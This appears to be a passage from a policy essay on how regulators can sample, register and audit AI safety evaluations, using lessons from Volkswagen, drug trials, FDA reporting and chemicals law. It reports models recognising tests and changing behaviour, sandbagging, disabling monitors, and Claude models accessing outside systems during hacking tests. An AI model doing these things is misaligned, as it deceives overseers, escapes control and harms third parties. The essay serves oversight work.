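An AI regulator should adopt that feature, because one transcript in which a model tries to disable its monitoring matters more than several in which it gives a rude answer. The regulator has less excuse for using such small samples, because reading another transcript takes minutes, while finding, inspecting and testing a privately owned car is expensive. An earlier amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, adjusted the maximum sample of cars partly because road tests had added to the burden.

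Small samples of cars can be useful because vehicles in a family share a design, so a design fault will show up in nearly all of them. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, so testing the same snapshot on ten servers would mostly repeat the same result. The prompts, tools and settings do vary. A regulator sampling an AI product in service should therefore spread its tests over different tasks and over the different services that offer the model.

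### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case shows that a sample of any size can mislead if the product behaves differently during tests. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes the US system at the time. Manufacturers tested their own vehicles after sale and reported the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency also tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its Michigan laboratory. It chose them at random and from consumer complaints, certification data and the manufacturers' results. Neither set of tests revealed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels.

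Outside researchers made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more on the road, so it hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions during ordinary driving in the United States. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that they tested just three cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Some had emissions far above the US standard, but the BMW met its targets, which suggested that the standard was achievable.

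Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, says that the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after EPA and CARB demanded an explanation. Its software recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software switched the full pollution controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States and reportedly in 11 million worldwide.

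More laboratory tests would not have helped, because if every car passes in the laboratory, p is zero under those conditions and the regulator will find no failures however many cars it tests. Testing three cars under different conditions was more informative than testing thousands in the usual way.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) applies to new types of car from November 29, 2026. Authorities that screen vehicles already on the market are to look for cars that detect a test and change their behaviour in a way the manufacturer did not document. They should use a variety of tests and compare the results with special thresholds instead of the ordinary emission limits, since the aim is to find a suspicious change in behaviour.

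AI regulators have the same problem, because some models can detect when they are being tested. A random sample of evaluation transcripts cannot show how a model behaves when it does not detect a test. The regulator also needs transcripts from ordinary use, where privacy law and users' agreements permit, or from conditions that closely resemble it. It can then compare the two sets, and a large difference would deserve investigation even if the model passed in both.

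The comparison is limited because a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending or expecting it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so investigators could eventually establish who was responsible.

### Who should draw the sample

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to draw the sample, as signatories to the EU Code do. This keeps sensitive transcripts inside the company until someone needs them. But the regulator cannot easily tell a random sample from a chosen one. Suppose 10% of transcripts contain a failure. A random sample of five will contain no failures 59% of the time. If the developer draws two samples and sends the one with fewer failures, it can send a failure-free sample 83% of the time, and with three draws, 93% of the time.

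This can happen even if the developer is honest. An employee might discard a sample because one transcript contains customers' data or comes from a run that crashed, and then draw again. The draft EU rules for cars guard against this by requiring a manufacturer to announce, before the first test, that it intends to test a family, and to report every test once, including failed and invalid ones.

For transcripts, the regulator can make the choice itself without holding the whole collection:

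1. The developer numbers all the transcripts from an evaluation and sends the regulator the list, with a content hash for each.
2. The regulator picks numbers at random, with extra picks from any group it considers risky.
3. The developer hands over those transcripts or opens them to inspectors on its premises.
4. The regulator checks that they match the hashes.

The developer cannot change a transcript or swap in a more favorable one after seeing which numbers the regulator picked, because the hash would no longer match. If it has to withhold a transcript for legal reasons, the regulator will know which one and can ask why. The procedure does not prove that the list was complete, but it takes the regulator little effort, so there is no good reason to let developers make the draw.

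An outside auditor could read most of the sample. Auditors may have more technical staff than the regulator and can work at the developer's offices. But a developer that pays an auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The regulator should therefore choose the transcripts even when an auditor reads them, and should reread some itself. Similarly, under the draft vehicle rules, the approval authority audits manufacturers' checks every year and may audit those by third parties.

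A regulator that did all the work itself would be the most independent reviewer but would have the least capacity. The EPA's few dozen tests a year covered only a tiny part of the American vehicle market. Government testing can also miss violations, and Yacobucci notes that Europe relied more on government tests before sale and also failed to catch Volkswagen.

The adopted EU regulation in EUR-Lex, which has applied since September 2023, requires both the manufacturer and the authority that approved the vehicle to check cars in service. Other authorities, the Commission and qualified third parties may perform parts of the checks. The 2022 draft required manufacturers to run at least the laboratory test on every vehicle family. The authority had to run both laboratory and road tests on at least 5% of each manufacturer's families a year, or at least two families, with an exception for small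 manufacturers. The authority could choose families by risk or at random, and recover the cost from the manufacturer.

A similar division would work for AI. The developer would run all the evaluations, the regulator would pick the transcripts, and auditors would read most of them. Each year the regulator would also repeat a few of each developer's evaluations under conditions the regulator chooses.

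Independent researchers should also have a role, since they found Volkswagen's deception. The draft vehicle rules required manufacturers to publish, free of charge, the data that outsiders need to select and test cars, and to supply more sensitive test procedures within five working days of a request. AI developers could give qualified researchers, on similar terms, the snapshot names, system prompts and settings used to produce their reported results.

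## How to keep unfavourable results from being left out

When the regulator picks transcripts at random from a developer's numbered list, the developer can't choose the flattering ones, but it can still leave a whole evaluation off the list. The best evidence on how much such omissions matter comes from medicine, because drug companies had to tell the FDA about their trials before anyone knew the results.

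### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to what medical journals published about the same trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA the trials it intends to rely on and name each trial's main measure of success in advance.

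| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the 74 drug trials to be positive. Only 51 of the trials were published, and 94% of those looked positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, with the inflation ranging from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data, so selective publication had inflated a real effect. A similar distortion in an AI evaluation could easily move a score to the safe side of a warning threshold.

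The 11 negative or questionable trials under "Published as positive" appeared in journals, but the articles presented them as successes. Regulators who only count reports could miss the same problem in AI evaluations. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the 22 unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

### The best of many private versions

Something similar has happened with AI models on a public ranking called Chatbot Arena. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one AI model will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

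*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an undisclosed Chatbot Arena policy that let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes an unbiased sample of results, and publishing only the highest score violates that assumption. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also submitted their own models to the site, where two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart.

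The 17 points came from chance alone. A gain of 100 points is probably too large to be chance, so much of it must reflect real differences between the versions. If the company then sells the version that scored highest, that part of the score fairly represents the product. But the Llama 4 variant that reached second place was tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different model.

### How a bad result can drop out of a safety report

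A low score looks better on tests of dangerous abilities, but the methods for leaving out unfavourable results are the same. The simplest is to drop a test. A developer can retire it openly, as OpenAI may do with two of its biological tests, or run it and never mention it, so outsiders see no sign that anything is missing.

A developer can also repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose a model must score below a warning line of 31% to pass. It averages 33%, and chance typically moves its score by 2 points from one run to the next. A single run has about a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one run passes is 58% with five runs and 82% with ten. Staff may do this without intending to cheat. They may blame a high score on a faulty setting, adjust it and run the test again, but not question a low score.

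Reporting only one version or setting can mislead just as badly. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, for example, OpenAI could have reported only the runs in which the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, and so left out almost all of Astra's attacks on outside targets. (OpenAI published both sets of runs.)

Moving a threshold afterwards is harder to detect when the original was vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they define the risk they will accept, and all of them got less than 25%, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time, and without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was justified. Anthropic handles this better in its August 2026 Risk Report, which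 has a section on policy changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can see that the thresholds moved, but they would need dated test records to learn whether the company already knew its models' scores when it moved them.

Finally, a developer can redact parts of a report. It may have good reasons, but readers of the public version can't tell how much the missing passages would have changed their minds. Some recent reviews of Anthropic's reports give some idea of how much redactions can matter.

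### What redactions kept from readers of Anthropic's reports

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), used the company's internal version of the August report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

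A reader of the public report would therefore have been roughly right about the risk in July 2026 but too confident in the monitoring. That error will matter more as models improve, because their limited abilities will no longer be a reason for reassurance. The review was light and based on a single document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes after the company's comments.

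A second review concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public report put the effect at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the doubt, which was the most useful information for anyone tracking whether the effect had reached a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

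In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were still difficult to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

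A statement on whether redactions affected a report's conclusions takes little effort to write and helps readers judge how far to trust what remains. The statement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was that no redacted information had been important to the conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. Regulators could require such a statement with every redacted public report, written by somebody who has read the full version and does not work for the developer.

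### A register of evaluations

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA held a list that predated the results. The equivalent for AI would be a *register of evaluations*, a list of every evaluation a developer plans or runs, which it fills in before it knows the result. The regulator would hold the register and date each entry. An entry could contain the following:

| Before the first run | After the last run |
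|---|---|
| The risk and the safety claim that the test bears on | The result of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones |
| Snapshot, safeguards, tools and instructions | Departures from the plan, with reasons |
| Planned number of runs and the rule for stopping | Whether the result is in the Model Report and, if not, why |
| Scoring method and warning line | Location of the transcripts and their deletion date |

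With these details on file, a test that the developer drops leaves an entry with no result, extra runs exceed the planned number, and a warning line moved after the test no longer matches the dated entry. The EU Code does not require signatories to list the evaluations they judge irrelevant, and the third item in the second column would add that requirement. Signatories could still leave an evaluation out of the Model Report, but the AI Office would know that it existed and could ask for it.

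Clinical trials offer evidence of how well registration works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Researchers then began registering their main measure of success in advance, and only 2 of the next 25 trials reported a benefit. Other things changed over those years, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

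Registration does not ensure that researchers keep to their plans. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials. Only 147 were adequately registered, meaning that the entry was made before the trial ended and clearly stated the main outcome. Of these, 46 reported a different main outcome in the journal. The effect of the switch could be judged in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. The journals could have caught this by checking the register. An AI regulator would need software to compare each filing with its register entry, and staff to follow up the differences.

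Deadlines need enforcement as well. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public register within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the researchers knew of no case in which it had.

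AI developers could also evade a register more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and ethical approval, which all leave traces. Someone at an AI company can try out a multiple-choice test in an afternoon and register it only if the score suggests the model is likely to pass.

### Run logs and the list behind a sample

To make it harder to leave out unfavourable results, the regulator can require a complete log of test runs. The developer's testing software would add a line whenever anyone started a run, recording the time, model snapshot and test. Each day the developer would send the regulator a content hash of the log, so that the developer could not later delete a line unnoticed. The regulator could then look for runs that began before they were entered in the register.

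A hash proves only that nobody altered the log after the hash was made. The log may still omit runs that staff started outside the official software. Large runs should show up in the company's computing records, but a test of a few hundred short questions probably would not, because it uses so little computing.

Lists can also be incomplete by accident, and then even an honest sample misleads. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, it had used an AI agent to search for these transcripts, and the search missed a set that should have been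 included. One of the missed transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

A regulator who sampled from the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found the fourth incident, whatever the sample size, because it was not in that set. The detection odds in the previous section do not apply here, because they assume that every transcript has some chance of selection.

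Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how well Claude judges transcripts of Claude models.

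Regulators can check a list for omissions by comparing it with other records. All four incidents occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, so comparing the list with that partner's records might have exposed the missing set sooner. Regulators could also compare it with testing companies' invoices, incident reports and entries in the register.

The fourth incident also shows why retention periods matter. Anthropic found it about seven months after it happened, and could not have done so if it had deleted test transcripts after six months. The EU Code sets no retention period for transcripts, but a regulator could require developers to keep them for as long as anyone offers the model and for some years afterwards. Storage does not seem to be a serious obstacle for a company that can search 481 million transcripts. Personal data and hazardous details are better reasons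 for a limit, and the developer could delete that material earlier if it recorded what it had removed.

### Claims and assumptions stated in advance

A register shows that a test took place, but the developer may still argue that an unfavourable result has no bearing on safety. This is harder if the developer has already written down the assumptions its safety case depends on. If OpenAI had formally assumed that Astra does not hide its abilities, for instance, it could hardly call evidence of deliberate underperformance irrelevant. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and justify such assumptions. These include that the stand-in tasks are valid, that testing fully elicited the model's abilities, and that evaluators considered every important way the model could cause harm. For predictions about future models, Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions,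 such as that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. Developers would publish their assumptions and justifications where that is safe, and outside experts would review them.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They say nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, especially for models acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no human thought of. Their rule would therefore stop most work on advanced models, and they appear to accept this. A regulator that cannot or will not halt development can still use their list of assumptions to decide which results a developer must report.

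*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) proposes a similar "claim inventory" for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would list each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and who may see that evidence. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, a confidential panel would examine it, and the paper would give reasons for each redaction. If the panel can't see the evidence, the claim could stay in the paper as background but could not support a conclusion such as "below threshold".

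A rule that lets developers withhold evidence, but not rely on what they withhold, would suit a regulator very well. It would be awkward to apply to tests related to biological weapons, which are among the most important and the hardest to share. Inspecting these on the developer's premises would usually solve the problem.

### Access to the unredacted record

Most of these checks work only if somebody outside the company can see the originals. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

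This is much better than reading a finished report, but it is voluntary. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's assessment, which ran from August to October. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also chose the evaluator. A regulator with legal powers of access, such as the AI Office, does not need such permission.

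Another weakness of confidential access is that the public cannot judge the people who have it. Cotra (2026), who works on such investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view on difficult questions of interpretation. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient reviewer, and other companies could copy safety methods that worked. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

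Cotra also doubts that checking companies' claims should be the priority, because most claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks more and better evidence would help more. This criticism also applies to the register. It can show that a developer reported every test it ran, but a developer that ran only weak tests would still have a perfect record.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

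If a developer keeps a test off both the register and the log, its staff may be the only people who know about it. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer on another team who came across an unreported result, or a contractor who ran the test. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

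Even protected employees may hesitate to speak up. Only three or four people may have worked on a test, so the company could easily guess who had spoken. An employee may also be unsure that anything illegal happened. The experts who felt that something was slightly off about GPT-4o in April 2025 had no violation to report. A register would make the decision to report easier, since "this test is missing" is a factual claim that the regulator can check without revealing who made it.

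Penalties have to be large enough to deter developers who might not be caught. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to its main duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If the Commission uses it, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

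The regulator should penalise a developer for omitting a result, whether or not the result was alarming. Otherwise the regulator and the developer will argue about how much the result mattered. The regulator should also treat a developer that finds and reports its own mistake far more leniently than one that conceals it. If Anthropic had expected the same fine for disclosing its fourth incident as for concealing it, the company would have had little reason to search another 481 million transcripts.

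### When the model recognises the test

Even if a developer registered every test, kept every transcript and reported every result, the record could still mislead if the model behaved differently during testing than in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026) as saying that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", and that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Bengio chaired the report, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

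METR (2026) raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. Its main disagreement was that the model's recognition of tests might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. In the four hacking incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to real systems. A model that has been told its environment is simulated may act more recklessly than it otherwise would. So neither a good nor a bad test result translates directly into a rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use.

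A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Registers and logs cannot prevent this, but they can preserve evidence of it. The developer could record how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and report results separately for those runs. That figure would be a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing test transcripts with transcripts from ordinary use is still a better check.

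### Leaving room for exploratory tests

The main objection to a register is that it would discourage exploration. Some of the most useful safety work starts with someone trying odd prompts to see what happens, with no hypothesis, fixed number of runs or warning line. If staff had to file a plan first and expected the regulator to ask about every strange result, they might explore less, and company lawyers might well advise them to.

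*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a voluntary public register for researchers and decides against it. The author expected it to take too much effort, miss private work and need the cooperation of most of the field. It might also draw attention to dangerous research, since even a gap in the list could show a newcomer what others had chosen not to publish. Most of these problems are smaller for a confidential register required by law, because it would cover private work, developers could not opt out, and only the regulator would see the gaps. The regulator would have to protect the register carefully, because a list of every dangerous ability that developers are testing for would be valuable to an attacker.

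The register can let developers label tests as exploratory. For these tests, the software could automatically create a one-line entry with the date, model snapshot, general subject and person responsible. Staff would not have to predict anything or justify stopping.

In return, a developer could not cite an exploratory test as evidence that a model is safe. To rely on a reassuring result, it would have to register a new test and run that. A worrying result would count immediately, and the developer would have to report it like any other severe result. This difference is reasonable because anyone who tries enough prompts will find some that the model handles well, while a single transcript of a model disabling its monitor proves that this can happen.

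Developers might then label every test exploratory to avoid filing plans, but they would gain little, since they would have no tests to support their safety case. A developer could still run a test informally, see a bad score and use the label to justify dropping the subject. But the run would be in the log, and the regulator could ask why no registered test followed.

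## How much of the filings to check and when to tighten or relax the rules

Registers, run logs and triggered reports contain more than a regulator's staff have time to check. The FDA has handled this problem badly in two opposite ways. It collected so many urgent reports about experimental drugs that the useful ones were hard to find, and it let medical device makers file millions of reports of malfunctions and injuries that doctors could not see.

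### Urgent drug reports that told the FDA little

A company testing a drug must send the FDA an expedited report when a patient has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The deadline is 15 days, or 7 if the patient dies. In 2010 the FDA revised its definitions to reduce the number of uninformative reports.

Jarow and other FDA officials examined the results in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). The agency's cancer office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 through 2014, and the number per experimental drug seemed to rise slightly after the revision. The officials randomly picked 160 reports from 2015 and found only 22 of them (14%) informative. If that share held for a typical year, about 2,400 of the office's reports were informative and more than 15,000 were not.

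*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) adds that over half of the sampled reports described side effects already listed in the drug's own documents. Only 38 met all three legal criteria, and 16 of those described events that the reviewers would have anticipated anyway. The FDA officials blamed fear of liability, rules that differ between countries, and unclear thresholds for reporting events together instead of one by one. A company may lose much more by withholding a report that later matters than by sending a useless one.

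The audit covered one office, and with a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could be from about 9% to 20%. Even at 20%, staff would read four uninformative reports for every informative one.

AI developers will have the same incentive to over-report, especially if regulators penalise every omission. The regulator can reduce the number of urgent reports by reserving that channel for severe or new kinds of failure and asking for counts of the rest. For example, a developer whose coding agent sometimes deletes files could report the number of cases each quarter and send full transcripts immediately only if the rate jumped or the agent began deleting backups too.

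Regulators should also review the reports they receive, so they can tell developers which ones they can stop sending. One person could read 160 reports in less than four working days, at ten minutes each.

### Device reports that doctors could not see

In the 1990s, about 15 FDA employees reviewed thousands of reports a month on faulty medical devices. Larry Kessler, a former official, told KFF Health News that many were so alike that reading them was "mind-numbing" (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*). The FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic spreadsheets so that its staff could look for new faults or sudden increases. It granted 108 such exemptions from 1997 on, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

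The spreadsheets went into an internal database, while doctors and researchers relied on a public one called MAUDE. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. One surgeon searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing, but more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA, said he had never heard of the programme.

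According to Kessler, staplers were an easy choice for summary reporting because they malfunctioned so often. Summary reporting moved these malfunctions out of public view.

The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the old reports. KFF Health News counts 5.7 million of them, while ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* puts the number at more than 6 million and says the release roughly doubled the number of public reports. The programme was meant to exclude severe or unexpected events, but a former FDA analyst who read the files found reports of implants that had ruptured or moved inside patients.

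The FDA had all this information from the start, but it began reviewing stapler safety only after the KFF story. Outsiders with access to the numbers might have pressed for a review years earlier.

The FDA's replacement scheme is better. Manufacturers of eligible devices can still summarise malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries go into MAUDE and cannot cover deaths or serious injuries. The FDA can also require individual reports again.

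An AI regulator could accept summaries of familiar failures on similar terms. Prompt injection is a likely candidate because it is well known and some attacks succeed against every developer's agents. If developers reported successful attacks only in confidential spreadsheets, a hospital choosing between two agents could not tell which one attackers fooled more often. The regulator should publish the counts and a list of the developers allowed to summarise, and set an end date for each permission.

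### A minimum share set by law

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, makes companies register the substances they produce or import and submit a file on each one's hazards and safe use. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) originally had to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band.

ECHA's first results, from 1,130 checks completed by the end of 2013, showed that 69% of the files broke the rules, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. Many did not identify the substance properly or did not justify leaving out a required study. ECHA's director warned against reading too much into the figure, because most of the checks had gone to files that software had picked out as having the most obvious gaps.

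*ECHA's results on data quality in REACH* (Ylä-Mononen, 2018) reports that from 2008 to 2017 ECHA checked 1,952 files, or 4.6% of those registered, and drafted demands for more data in 1,342 cases. It checked 7.3% of the files in the highest tonnage band but less than 1.5% in each of the two lowest. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019) put the share of deficient files at only about one-third, presumably because the Commission counted differently.

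*Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum to 20%. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach it for substances above 100 tonnes a year and has until the end of 2027 for the rest. The regulation describes 20% as realistic given the agency's resources, so the figure reflects what ECHA could manage as well as what the problem required.

More checking has not brought the failure rate down. In 2020 ECHA made 271 checks and asked for more data in 88% of them, according to the consultancy CIRS Group. In 2023 it made 301 checks and sent companies 251 decisions demanding data, the National Law Review reports. These figures don't show whether the files are getting better or worse overall, because ECHA still looks mainly for bad ones.

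Only random checks can answer that question. In its 2014 strategy, *Safer chemicals*, ECHA gave priority to substances with suspected data gaps and high exposure, but still selected a small portion of dossiers at random so that no company "can be certain that their dossier will not be examined". An AI regulator should do the same and publish the results of the random checks separately.

The checks improved the files that ECHA opened. Ylä-Mononen's figures show that from 2012 to 2017, companies supplied the missing information by the deadline in 692 follow-ups and missed the deadline in 114. When a company still does not comply, ECHA has to rely on national authorities, because it cannot take a substance off the market itself. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), the agency still lists data quality and late updates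 among its problems.

Requiring regulators to check a minimum share of companies' files would make little sense for AI. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, has tens of thousands of files, while the EU Code's safety chapter covers perhaps 5 to 15 companies, so the AI Office can open every Model Report. A minimum would be more useful for the evaluation records within each report. If a report had 40 records, a 20% rule would mean checking eight. If three of the 40 were misreported, that check would have about an even chance of catching at least one.

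A legal minimum makes it harder for a government to cut checking quietly when budgets are tight or developers complain. But an agency can meet a quota with easy checks. ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?* explains that some of its targeted checks cover only one or two items and rely on software that screens the whole database. An AI law should therefore require each check to include, at a minimum, comparing the reported score with the transcripts, regrading a random sample and confirming which model snapshot the developer tested.

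### Deciding by risk

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chooses what to check by risk. An aircraft manufacturer has to demonstrate that each part of a new design meets the safety requirements, and EASA decides how closely to examine each demonstration. It calls this its *level of involvement*. The British version of the rule, in UK CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, lists four things for the regulator to consider:

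- novel or unusual features
- the complexity of the design or of the demonstration
- how critical the design is to safety
- the company's performance and experience in that field.

According to the aviation training provider Sassofia (2021), EASA first uses novelty, complexity and the company's record to estimate how likely it is that a fault has gone unnoticed. It then adds criticality to assign a risk class, which determines how deeply it investigates. The inputs are crude. A part is either novel or not, complex or not, and critical or not, and the company's performance is rated low, medium or high.

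In an early EASA draft (2012), a company's record could greatly affect how much the regulator checked. If an item was either critical or in a new field, EASA would verify the demonstration of a company in the lowest performance class, sample the work of one in the middle class and check nothing from one in the top class. Exempting the top class would be too generous for AI, because the companies with the best records may also build the most dangerous models.

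EASA wanted a simple method and declined to give novelty or complexity extra weight in its reply to comments, *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*. Even so, the memorandum explaining the criteria had grown to 71 pages by its third issue (EASA, 2024).

The table applies the four criteria to some AI evaluations, assuming that the developer has an average record.

| Evaluation | Novel | Complex | Critical | What the regulator does |
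|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | No | No | Yes | Regrades a random sample of answers |
| Replay of past coding tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Regrades a sample and plants known failures to test the monitor |
| First test of always-on agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeats part of the test under its own conditions |
| Swearing and bad manners | No | No | No | Checks it only if the random draw picks it |

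This uses the regulator's limited time much better than a flat percentage would, but it has two weaknesses. Developers can work out which tests the regulator will probably ignore, so some checks still have to be random. The ratings can also go out of date, as they would have for Boeing's MCAS software, so the regulator should re-rate an evaluation whenever the model gets new tools or permissions.

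### Switching rules from factory inspection

Buyers of factory goods have long adjusted their inspections to a supplier's results. The main international standard, ISO 2859-1, covers goods that arrive in batches. The buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when to change the strictness of inspection:

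| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | The buyer rejects 2 out of 5 or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened | Normal | The buyer accepts 5 batches in a row |
| Tightened | No further inspection | The buyer rejects 5 batches while inspection is tightened |
| Normal | Reduced | The supplier's switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | The buyer rejects 1 batch |

A good batch adds two or three points to the switching score and a bad one resets it to zero, so a supplier needs at least ten good batches in a row to qualify for reduced inspection. An older American military standard simply required ten (SQC Online, *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*). The contents page of ISO's latest edition (2026) also lists skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer accepts some batches without inspecting them.

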